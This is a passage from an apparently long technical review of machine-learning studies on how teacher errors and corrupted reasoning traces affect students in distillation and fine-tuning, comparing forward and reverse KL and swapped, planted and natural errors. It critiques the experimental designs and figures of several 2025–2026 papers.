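The factor p(1 − p) arises because reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability of writing it. When the teacher scores only the tokens the student writes, a student that ends the list early once in 1,400 attempts can have that ending reinforced only that often. Calculating over the whole vocabulary scores every token each time, but still multiplies each score by the student's probability of writing that token. The table shows the push per unit of η when q is 20 per cent.

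| Student's probability of the error | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 3% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

At the lowest probability, forward KL pushes almost 50 times as hard. At 10 per cent, the two are close.

The researchers tested whether this difference in size causes the difference in transmission by changing the gradient (the direction and size of the training update) only at the error decision. In one arm, they enlarged reverse KL's gradient there to the size it would have had under forward KL, and left its direction and the rest of the list unchanged. In another, they shrank forward KL's gradient there to reverse KL's size. All of these arms used the whole vocabulary.

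| Training | Early endings, Qwen3 | Early endings, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Reverse KL, enlarged at the error decision | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Forward KL | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| Forward KL, shrunk at the error decision | 8.8% | 0% |

This is strong causal evidence because the arms differ only in the size of the gradient at one place. A larger gradient there was enough to transmit the error in both families. Shrinking the gradient stopped transmission in Llama but only halved it in Qwen3, where updates elsewhere in the list must also have moved the decision.

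However, the formula predicts the speed badly. Reverse KL's gradient at the decision started at one fiftieth the size of forward KL's, yet tripling it raised the error rate by 7.2 points in 42 steps. When the researchers measured the decision in 1,424 contexts, the amount it changed did not depend on how likely the error had been in each one. The formula assumes that each decision changes independently, but a real model uses the same weights for every decision, and Adam rescales each weight's updates. The researchers use the formula to explain which direction of KL transmits the error and where the error rate settles, and make no claim about speed.

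The tripling result also shows that a developer who adds a little forward KL for other reasons would lose most of the protection that reverse KL gives. Training that mixed 5 per cent forward KL with 95 per cent reverse KL raised the error rate by 9.6 points.

### When reverse KL transmits the error

With five times as much training, 3 of 8 Qwen3 runs acquired the error under reverse KL and ended near the teacher's rate. The other five never exceeded one error in 800 answers. When the team calculated reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, all five runs acquired the error. With the sampled version, 2 of 8 Olmo runs and 1 of 24 Llama runs acquired it on the same task. If three in eight runs acquire an error, a team that trains three seeds has about a one in four chance of missing it.

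Reverse KL also transmits an error quickly if the student already makes it, even very rarely. The researchers prepared Qwen3 students with different starting error rates and trained each for 42 steps. The error rate rose by 1.0 percentage point in the student starting at 0.05 per cent, by 11.7 points in the one starting at 0.11 per cent, and by 19.8 points in the one starting at 1.3 per cent. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student, the shift from slow to fast transmission occurred at a starting rate between 0.09 and 0.33 per cent.

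Rates this low are hard to detect. If a student makes an error in 0.1 per cent of its answers, a check of 800 answers has a 45 per cent chance of finding none, and a developer would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Even if a developer has never seen the student make a particular mistake, the student may easily be making it often enough for reverse KL to transmit it.

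A student can also pick up a rare error from the teacher while learning a common correction. The researchers prepared a student that often continued past the end of the list, where the teacher would have stopped. Distillation with reverse KL corrected this but also raised early endings by 9.0 points. Distillation from a clean teacher corrected the overrun equally well without causing early endings. Learning to stop sooner therefore led to early endings only when the teacher itself sometimes stopped too soon.

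Some recipes make the problem worse by extrapolating, which exaggerates the difference between the teacher and the starting student to push the student beyond its teacher. With an extrapolation coefficient of 1.4 (1 means none), the error rate of the student that began at 1.3 per cent rose by 48.1 percentage points, compared with 19.8 without extrapolation, although its teacher erred in only 19.4 per cent of answers.

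Many tests can miss these errors because they always take a model's most probable next token, and an error with a probability of 20 per cent is not the most probable choice. Under such a test, 99.7 per cent of the lists from Qwen3 students trained with forward KL were valid, although about 13 per cent of their sampled lists ended early. Testers need to sample answers at the setting people will use.

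### Natural phrases in mathematics

The early ending is a synthetic error that depends on a single token. To see whether natural behaviour spreads in the same way, ErrOPD examined a mathematics run in which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher under reverse KL. It looked for phrases that the teacher used more often than the starting student did. Of these phrases, 1,248 did not appear in any of 1,024 answers from the starting student.

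The student picked up those phrases quickly, whereas it should have been slow to do so if rarity delayed natural behaviour too. For the median absent phrase, the student had closed about 90 per cent of its gap with the teacher after 10 steps and 97 per cent after 30. Across all 4,787 phrases, how often the student used a phrase at the start had almost no correlation (0.07) with how fully it adopted that phrase.

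This run was much longer in effect than the list experiments. The researchers measured the budget as learning rate times prompts per step times steps, which gives

(10⁻⁵ × 1,024 × 30) / (10⁻⁶ × 128 × 42) ≈ 57.

Even ten steps used about 19 times the training budget of a list run. The mathematics result could therefore mean that natural behaviour spreads faster than planted errors, or only that the student had enough training for the delay to end.

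"Never produced" is also a weaker condition here than it sounds. A phrase that the student uses in 0.1 per cent of its answers has a 36 per cent chance of being absent from 1,024 of them, and reverse KL was already transmitting the planted error when the student used a phrase in about 0.1 per cent of answers. Most of the phrases consisted of words the student already used, so it may have assigned the individual words a fairly high probability even if the whole phrase was new. The student's answers also grew from 1,464 to about 8,900 tokens, which gave every phrase more opportunities to appear.

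The researchers therefore claim a delay only for planted errors at single decisions, within the budgets they tested. They do not claim that the delay extends to natural behaviour in general or that reverse KL blocks errors. The phrases were not necessarily mistakes, so the run shows that a student adopts its teacher's writing style but does not measure how many wrong answers it inherits. Planting a rare error in the mathematics teacher and repeating the run would separate the effect of the kind of behaviour from that of the budget.

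A trait between these two cases gave the same split as the planted errors. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) told a teacher to reason in Spanish. According to *ErrOPD*, the student picked up the language from on-policy training with forward KL but not with reverse KL. In Piskorz et al.'s main experiments, though, reverse KL gave less consistent results. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, students scored 71 to 73 per cent with forward KL at either of two learning rates, but 35 to 72 per cent with reverse KL. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for good and bad behaviour, so reverse KL might also delay the learning of a rare skill that the developer wants the student to have. ErrOPD did not test this.

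### Natural errors in the teacher's grades

A planted error is a wrong habit in the teacher's own output, but an ordinary teacher can also misjudge the student's output. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared solutions with right and wrong final answers to the same problem, and on some tasks teachers assigned a higher probability to the wrong solution more than half the time.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, measured such misjudgements on 500 mathematics problems, using one right and one wrong student solution for each. They looked at the tokens of the final answer and counted a grade as noisy if it discouraged a right answer or encouraged a wrong one. The noise rate was 30.6 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6 per cent for one with 235 billion parameters. The largest teacher discouraged nearly all answers, including 97.8 per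 cent of right ones and 96.6 per cent of wrong ones, so its grades barely distinguished between the two.

Ding and Zhang then trained students on all solutions, only those with noisy grades, or only those without. All three groups reached similar accuracy on competition problems. Ding and Zhang conclude that students are insensitive to noise in the teacher's grades.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because its definition of noise covers only the final answer. A solution can run to thousands of tokens, and the student also learned from the grades on all the other tokens, but nobody measured the quality of those grades. The experiment also has no oracle arm with corrected grades.

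Another result may explain why the teacher's mistakes mattered so little. When Ding and Zhang replaced every grade with the same fixed penalty and trained on the 20 per cent of tokens the student had found least probable, accuracy rose about as much as with the teacher. As with random rewards in reinforcement learning, much of the improvement seems to have come from strengthening what the model already tended to do. A run in which correct grades add little is a poor test of whether wrong grades are harmful, because there is little benefit for them to undo.

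### A language model as the oracle

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) measured everything a student inherits from an imperfect teacher, whereas ErrOPD follows one error at a time. The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters as the oracle and defined its probabilities as correct. A smaller teacher and an even smaller student first learned from a sample of the oracle's answers. The student then learned from the teacher, using 200,000 to 500,000 prompts for summarisation, translation or following instructions.

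The teacher's errors in this design are natural and come from its limited size and training. Because the oracle is a model, the researchers could still calculate how far the student was from both the correct probabilities and the teacher's. They called it teacher hacking if the student kept moving closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle.

This happened when the student trained for many passes over a fixed set of the teacher's answers. In the main summarisation experiment, the student's distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, while its distance from the teacher continued to fall. When the teacher or the student generated new answers for every batch, both distances fell throughout 50 passes. The harm also did not appear in the first one to three passes over fixed answers, and replacing 10 per cent of the fixed data with new student answers stopped the distance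 from the oracle from rising.

Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also have moved away from the teacher on new prompts. The boundary is not always clear. With the largest teacher and smallest student, the distance from the teacher also rose slightly, and they classed that case as overfitting. The same flawed teacher did no such harm when it supplied fresh answers, so its errors alone cannot explain the harm. Training a student for 50 passes on a fixed set of the *oracle's* answers would show whether a flawed teacher is needed. That student would also serve as an oracle arm. Without one, the experiment shows when more distillation starts to do harm, but not how much the teacher's errors harm the student.

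*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows, for a simplified theoretical model, that a student that copies its teacher perfectly is left with exactly the teacher's error. Developers cannot detect that error by measuring how closely the student matches the teacher, so they have to check the teacher separately.

Tiapkin and colleagues found the same pattern with forward and reverse KL. This may seem to contradict ErrOPD because the two experiments measured different things. Tiapkin and colleagues measured an average distance over everything a student writes, which one rare decision barely changes, while ErrOPD counted a single known error. In ErrOPD, reverse KL moved the student closer to its teacher overall but left the planted error almost untouched, and an average would have shown only the progress. However, an average can detect a general drift away from the oracle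 that a count of one known error would miss. Developers therefore need the count to check for a particular teacher mistake and the average to check for overtraining.

### Corrupted contexts and real student outputs

Another source of error in on-policy distillation is that the teacher must judge text it would not have written. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this weakens the teacher's guidance. In self-distillation, the teacher and student start as the same model, but the teacher is also given the correct solution. The study measured how often the teacher's most probable next token matched the one in that solution on 200 decimal arithmetic problems.

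| Text before the token (4-billion-parameter model) | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct solution so far | 80.4% |
| The same text with every token replaced at random | 3.8% |
| The untrained student's own attempt | 6.5% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced more tokens. The problem, the solution and the teacher stayed the same, so the damaged text must have caused the fall. Real student attempts gave a similar figure, but they may not damage the teacher's guidance in the same way.

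The measure does not justify that conclusion, because it compares the teacher's prediction with the token at the same position in the correct solution. If a student's working is valid but has one extra word, that word shifts every later token, and a teacher that continues the student's text sensibly will score close to zero. Random replacement doesn't shift any tokens, so the two low figures may have different causes, and the one for real attempts probably exaggerates how much useful guidance the teacher had lost.

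Yang and colleagues also examined 200 attempts by a partly trained student and grouped them by where each first departed from the correct solution. The teacher's accuracy after that point was 20.5 per cent when the departure came about a fifth of the way through and 82.7 per cent when it came in the last tenth. These are natural errors, but the comparison sorts attempts instead of changing them, so the groups may differ in other ways. The accuracy after late departures is higher than the 80.4 per cent with fully correct text, which suggests that the last tokens of a solution are easier to predict.

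The researchers acknowledge that random corruption cannot fully reproduce the structured errors in real attempts, where each mistake follows from earlier ones. A better-matched test would use real attempts with an error at a known step, along with two copies of each, one with random tokens at that step and one with the correct step. The teacher would then finish all three versions. Scoring the final answer instead of individual tokens would also remove the problem with positions.

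*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes close to the natural-error part of this test. A teacher finished mathematics solutions from increasingly long portions of students' wrong attempts. As the portions grew, the share it finished correctly fell from 82 to 29 per cent, and the share that ended with the student's own wrong answer rose from 1 to 35 per cent, which was half of all failures at the longest portions. The teacher rarely gave that answer when it solved the problem from scratch.

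The teacher could still find errors in the text it was following. When the researchers asked it to list the student's errors, 73 to 81 per cent of those it listed were real, however badly it did at finishing the solution. This figure does not measure how many errors it missed. A student's mistake can thus lead the teacher to recommend the same mistake, much as a weak teacher's errors mislead a stronger student that can imitate them. The corruption experiment could not have revealed this, because random tokens contain no particular wrong answer for the teacher to adopt.

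## Reasoning traces: wrong steps that do little harm and realistic errors that do not help

In the last distillation experiment, a mistake in a student's working often led the teacher to the same wrong answer, but training a model on faulty working does not always do such damage. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes. The models did slightly better when the working in their training data came from other mazes. Later experiments with arithmetic and medicine show that this result depends on the task and on whether researchers score the answers or the working.

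### How a wrong trace can reach the right answer

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the working that a language model writes before its answer. When developers train a small model on traces, a training example can have errors in its trace, its final answer or both. Several of the experiments below corrupt the trace but keep the answer correct.

Some wrong steps do not change the result. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a problem in which each marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). To count a manatee's organs, a trace should add the glands to the ilea. A trace that adds the manatees to the ilea makes no sense but gets the same total.

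A trace can also help a model without making sense to a reader. A language model computes each token in a separate pass, and the tokens it has already written carry its progress from one pass to the next. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore distinguishes reasoning tokens, which store the state of a computation, from reasoning text, which is the meaning a reader finds in the same tokens. The tokens could still store a state the model can use when the text is wrong.

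### Mazes paired with the wrong traces

In the maze experiment, the model received a 30-by-30 grid and had to give a list of moves from start to goal. The oracle was A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares it could explore next. At each step it takes the square with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining, then adds that square's free neighbours to the list. The traces record each of these operations, so a program can replay a trace and find the first illegal step.

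Stechly and colleagues trained a network of about 380 million parameters from random weights on 50,000 mazes. One arm had only the mazes and their correct paths. The oracle arm added each maze's own A* trace. The synthetic arm kept every maze and path but shuffled the traces between mazes. The table gives the percentage of mazes the model solved out of 1,000 test mazes of each type.

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
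|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 35.1 | 50.1 | 51.6 |
| No loops, many short dead ends | 35.0 | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| No loops, long corridors | 21.8 | 30.8 | 41.7 |
| Open caves with loops | 0.0 | 2.5 | 26.0 |
| Walls placed at random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

A swapped trace has the right format and vocabulary and is a correct search of some maze. As a set, the swapped traces have exactly the same lengths as the originals. But the walls, start and goal in a swapped trace differ from those of the maze in the question, so nearly every trace in the synthetic arm is wrong. None of that model's correct solutions came with a valid trace, compared with 95.2 per cent of the oracle arm's correct solutions on the familiar type of maze.

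The swapped arm's lead of 1.5 points on familiar mazes could easily be chance, but its leads of 10.9 points on long corridors and 23.5 on caves are too large to be sampling error. Stechly and colleagues speculate that intermediate tokens add to the prompt and make a correct answer more likely, whatever they mean.

Broken traces may explain much of the swapped arm's advantage on unfamiliar mazes. In a later set of runs, the team trained models on mazes with randomly placed walls. Averaged over the five test types, the swapped arm solved 62.1 per cent and the oracle arm 44.7. But 31 per cent of the oracle arm's traces contained text that the program could not parse, compared with 4 per cent of the swapped arm's. Models in these experiments often kept writing until they ran out of room. A model that has learned to use its trace will probably fail when the trace breaks down, but one trained on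 irrelevant traces has learned to ignore them. The swapped arm also did better on all five types with different starting weights, so its advantage is probably real.

The result looks different in a larger, pretrained model. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same three kinds of data, with the A* steps written in English.

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
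| Same type as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| No loops, many short dead ends | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| No loops, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Open caves with loops | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Walls placed at random | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Stechly and colleagues take these preliminary results as a sign that their findings can generalise, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained model, which solved 1.3 per cent of familiar mazes. The model trained without traces is a better comparison, because it was trained on the same correct paths. The swapped-trace model did no better than that model on four of the five maze types, and on long corridors, swapping the traces removed the whole 21-point benefit of correct ones.

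### Arithmetic problems that need a trace

Puduppully and colleagues tried the same swap on iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that records which quantities each answer depends on. They trained 124-million-parameter models from random weights on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23 operations. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15 per cent.

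They also tried a milder corruption that shuffles words only in a trace's opening sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
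| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The swapped model's accuracy on familiar problem lengths was 82 per cent, which the abstract describes as high but is lower than the model's accuracy with no traces. Short problems also dominate that average. On problems with 15 operations, swapping the traces lowered accuracy by 79 points compared with the oracle arm.

The form of the answer may explain why swapping was so much worse here than in the mazes. A path is a long list of moves, so the model can work it out as it writes. An iGSM answer is a single number, so a model without a usable trace must carry out all 15 operations before it writes anything relevant. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an easy test would be to ask the maze model for only the length of the path.

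When 10 per cent of the sentences in the traces were shuffled, no trace passed the checker, yet accuracy did not fall. The checker rejects a whole trace for one unreadable sentence, even though an opening sentence often only copies a number from the problem. It therefore marks as invalid both a trace with one scrambled line, which still contains the rest of the working, and a trace about another problem, which contains none of it.

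A model trained on correct traces can still write invalid ones. The model trained this way wrote an invalid trace for 0.5 per cent of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, and for 31.6 per cent on problems with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

### Question answering with planted mistakes

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, built traces with two steps that a program can check, first the type of question and then the fact that answers it. For example, one question is where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University. Its type is "during", and the relevant fact is that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the synthetic arm, they used a rule to choose a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the correct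 answer. The table gives final-answer accuracy on three datasets.

| Dataset | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI (short puzzles) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
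| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces beat wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons. In five of the seven, the model did best with either no trace or wrong traces. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that a model learns the structure of the trace and ignores its meaning, which would make wrong traces harmless. A trace with only two short steps may also help the model so little, even when correct, that errors in it do little harm.

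The corruption may not have worked as intended on CoTemp QA and MARCO. Models trained on supposedly wrong facts still quoted the right fact in their traces for 44 to 75 per cent of test questions, and on MARCO they did so more often than models trained on correct facts. Either some of the planted facts were right or the scoring was too lenient, and reading a few dozen training examples would show which. The bAbI results don't have this problem, because models trained on wrong facts there never quoted the right one. On bAbI, the planted mistakes lowered Llama's score by 8.2 points but did not lower Qwen's.

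### A teacher's own wrong solutions

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests natural errors instead of synthetic ones such as swapped or planted traces. The researchers had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A program compared the final answers with the known ones and sorted the solutions into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on either the correct set or the incorrect one. The incorrect solutions keep their wrong final answers, so both the reasoning and the answer contain errors.

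On five mathematics benchmarks, models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7 per cent of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones, and 94.7 per cent of their improvement over the original model. They improved even on the problems whose wrong answers they were trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13 per cent of the training problems before fine-tuning, 36.4 per cent after training on correct solutions and 34.6 per cent after training on wrong ones.

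Yu and colleagues conclude that the student mainly learns a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through. To support this, they trained larger models only on problems those models could already solve at least seven times in eight. Accuracy on other problems rose about as much as after training on 3,000 random problems, although the models had few new answers to learn.

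The two sets of solutions differ in more than correctness, however. Problems that the teacher always solved appear only in the correct set, and problems that it never solved appear only in the incorrect set, so the wrong solutions belong to harder problems on average. The incorrect set is also 16 per cent larger. Both differences could hide some of the harm. The researchers already had the data to run a cleaner test, using only problems with both correct and incorrect solutions and taking equal numbers of each per problem.

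The sorting is also a poor measure of whether the steps are right. The solutions averaged about 1,300 tokens, and one slip near the end is enough to put an otherwise sound solution in the incorrect set, while a solution with several mistakes that cancel out goes into the correct set. If most steps were right in both sets, a student that learns from every token learned nearly the same thing from each. Wrong final answers did more harm when used to assign rewards in reinforcement learning, where the answer alone determines which solutions the model learns from.

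Adding wrong solutions can help when correct ones are scarce. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 512 correct solutions averaged 20.4 per cent, and adding five wrong solutions for each correct one raised this to 26.4 per cent. The larger set also gave the model about six times as many training steps, which may account for part of the gain. As in the early experiments with random labels, adding wrong examples is much less risky than replacing correct ones with them.

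### Better answers, worse medical reasoning

These results are all based on final answers. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, also scored the reasoning steps. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on solutions to medical exam questions written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, and tested it on 1,273 new questions. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged each written step separately and was told to ignore tone and confidence. The error rates exclude steps the judge marked as uncertain.

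| Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Accuracy, one answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with an error, where both versions of the student answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Steps with an error, judged by a clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

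The percentages depend on the judge, since two other judges agreed with each other only moderately, but every judge found more errors after training. Hiding the correct answer from the judge made little difference. On a subset of 500 questions, the error rate still rose after training, from 28.8 to 46.2 per cent. The clinician's check is weaker support than it looks because it covered only 150 steps. If these were split equally among the teacher and the two versions of the student, the rise of 13 points is less than one and a half standard errors.

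Most of the accuracy gain came from questions where the right option already had the second most votes before training. This was true of 123 of the 159 questions on which the majority answer changed from wrong to right, and a small shift in votes was enough to move the right option to first. Scoring only the chosen letter tests very little of the reasoning, so a model can get better at choosing while making more false claims about symptoms and mechanisms. The error rate rose most in steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses, from 31.1 to 61.8 per cent.

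The evidence suggests a cause other than the teacher's mistakes. After training, the student's error rate was almost three times its teacher's, so it cannot simply have copied the errors. In another arm, the student learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which was probably a less accurate teacher because it made errors in 31.5 per cent of steps in a separate audit. Yet that student's error rate rose only to 41.1 per cent. Jiang and colleagues think that a capable student learns to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. An arm trained on DeepSeek's solutions with every false step corrected would show how much of the rise, if any, came from errors in the training data.

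The effect does not hold for every dataset or student model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, the step error rate hardly changed. With the medical data, the accuracy of a weaker student, Mistral-7B, rose from 48.6 to 67.6 per cent, and its step error rate fell from 56.5 to 49.1 per cent.

Whether training did harm thus depends on whether researchers score the answers or the reasoning. The medical student model's answer accuracy rose by 9.7 points, but its step error rate rose by 19.7 points. In the maze experiments, training on swapped traces did not reduce the number of mazes solved, but it left the model producing no valid traces. A developer who shows only the answer can reasonably ignore the trace, but one who shows the reasoning to doctors or trains another model on it has to check the steps separately, because filtering for correct answers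 would still leave many false claims in the reasoning.

Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the readability of four kinds of trace. Long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were the hardest to follow, but they produced the most accurate student models in most of the tests. The correct traces built from rules were the easiest to follow and produced the least accurate student models.

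### Teaching self-correction with injected errors

Researchers can also inject errors to help a model. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, borrowed the idea from self-driving cars. A car trained only on perfect driving does not learn how to return to its lane, so engineers randomly shift the camera view during training and teach the car to steer back. Wu and colleagues wanted to teach language models to recover from wrong steps in the same way.

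They started with correct traces for two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. To inject an error, they replaced one correct step with three:

1. a wrong version of the step;
2. a fixed sentence announcing a mistake;
3. the original correct step.

The model had the wrong step in its context but was not trained to produce it, so it learned only to flag and correct the mistake. In the synthetic arm, 20 per cent of the traces had one to four such errors at random positions. The control arm had only correct traces. Wu and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in each arm.

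To make the errors realistic, the researchers read the mistakes that trained models made in multiplication and wrote six rules to imitate them. Half of the corrupted additions, for example, wrongly added or dropped a carried 1. To check the synthetic errors against natural ones, they collected 100 multiplication traces for each model in which the control arm had made a mistake, cut each trace just before the first wrong step, and drew 10,000 synthetic errors for that step. The model's exact error appeared at least once in 95.3 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0 per cent for Gemma 3 and 96.0 per cent for Llama 3.2.

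An error with a probability of only 1 in 3,300 would appear at least once in 10,000 draws 95 per cent of the time, so a single appearance is weak evidence of a match. Comparing frequencies is more convincing. The rules gave the exact natural error a probability above 15 per cent in about 70 per cent of Qwen's cases and 30 per cent of Gemma's. A probability that high is a close match for a step with many possible wrong results.

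The training nevertheless improved accuracy only a little. It added less than 5 points in multiplication for every model. In Sudoku, it added roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma.

To find out why, the researchers had each model continue traces that stopped right after a wrong step. Some of the wrong steps were synthetic and others came from the control arm. The table shows how often the continuations flagged a mistake.

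| Model and task | Synthetic errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen corrected 99 per cent of the synthetic errors in multiplication but only 40 per cent of the natural ones. It sometimes flagged a mistake but failed to correct it, usually by writing the same wrong step again. Neither more random sampling nor giving the correction more weight in training helped much.

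Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, at least for a program or a person, but the models still missed most natural errors. They explain that a model's own errors depend on the context. The injected errors covered the natural ones as a collection, but the model learned to correct only the injected kind, and this did not carry over to the situations in which it makes its own errors.

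The positions of the errors could explain this. Qwen's control arm solved 92 per cent of the seven-step multiplication problems, so if mistakes at different steps are independent, it got nearly 99 per cent of steps right. An error injected at a random step will therefore almost always fall where the model can already work out the correct result, and the model only has to detect that the written number differs from its own. A natural error comes from the model's own calculation, so repeating the calculation gives the same wrong number and does not reveal the error.

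The coverage test could not detect this problem. It checked whether the rules could produce the model's error at the steps where the model had failed, but training rarely applied the rules to those steps. Synthetic imitations of crowd labels had a similar gap, because they copied which classes people confuse but not which pictures they mislabel. Wu and colleagues report that more complex ways of choosing the positions brought no improvement, but they do not describe them, so it is unclear whether any targeted the steps that were hard for each model.

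Prompting a language model to write more natural mistakes did not work either. In early trials, the model often pointed out its deliberate error or wrote one that no model would plausibly make.

The experiment did not train the model on its own errors followed by the correct steps, so it cannot show that natural errors would have taught self-correction where synthetic ones failed. Adding this training condition would be easy for these two tasks, since a program can supply the correct step. Wu and colleagues left it out because collecting a model's own errors comes close to reinforcement learning, which they were trying to avoid.

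Their result suggests that making synthetic errors look more realistic would probably not be enough. To put errors in the right places, a team would first have to run the model and record where it fails. That record would already be a collection of natural errors, and the team would have to collect them again as training changed which steps the model gets wrong.
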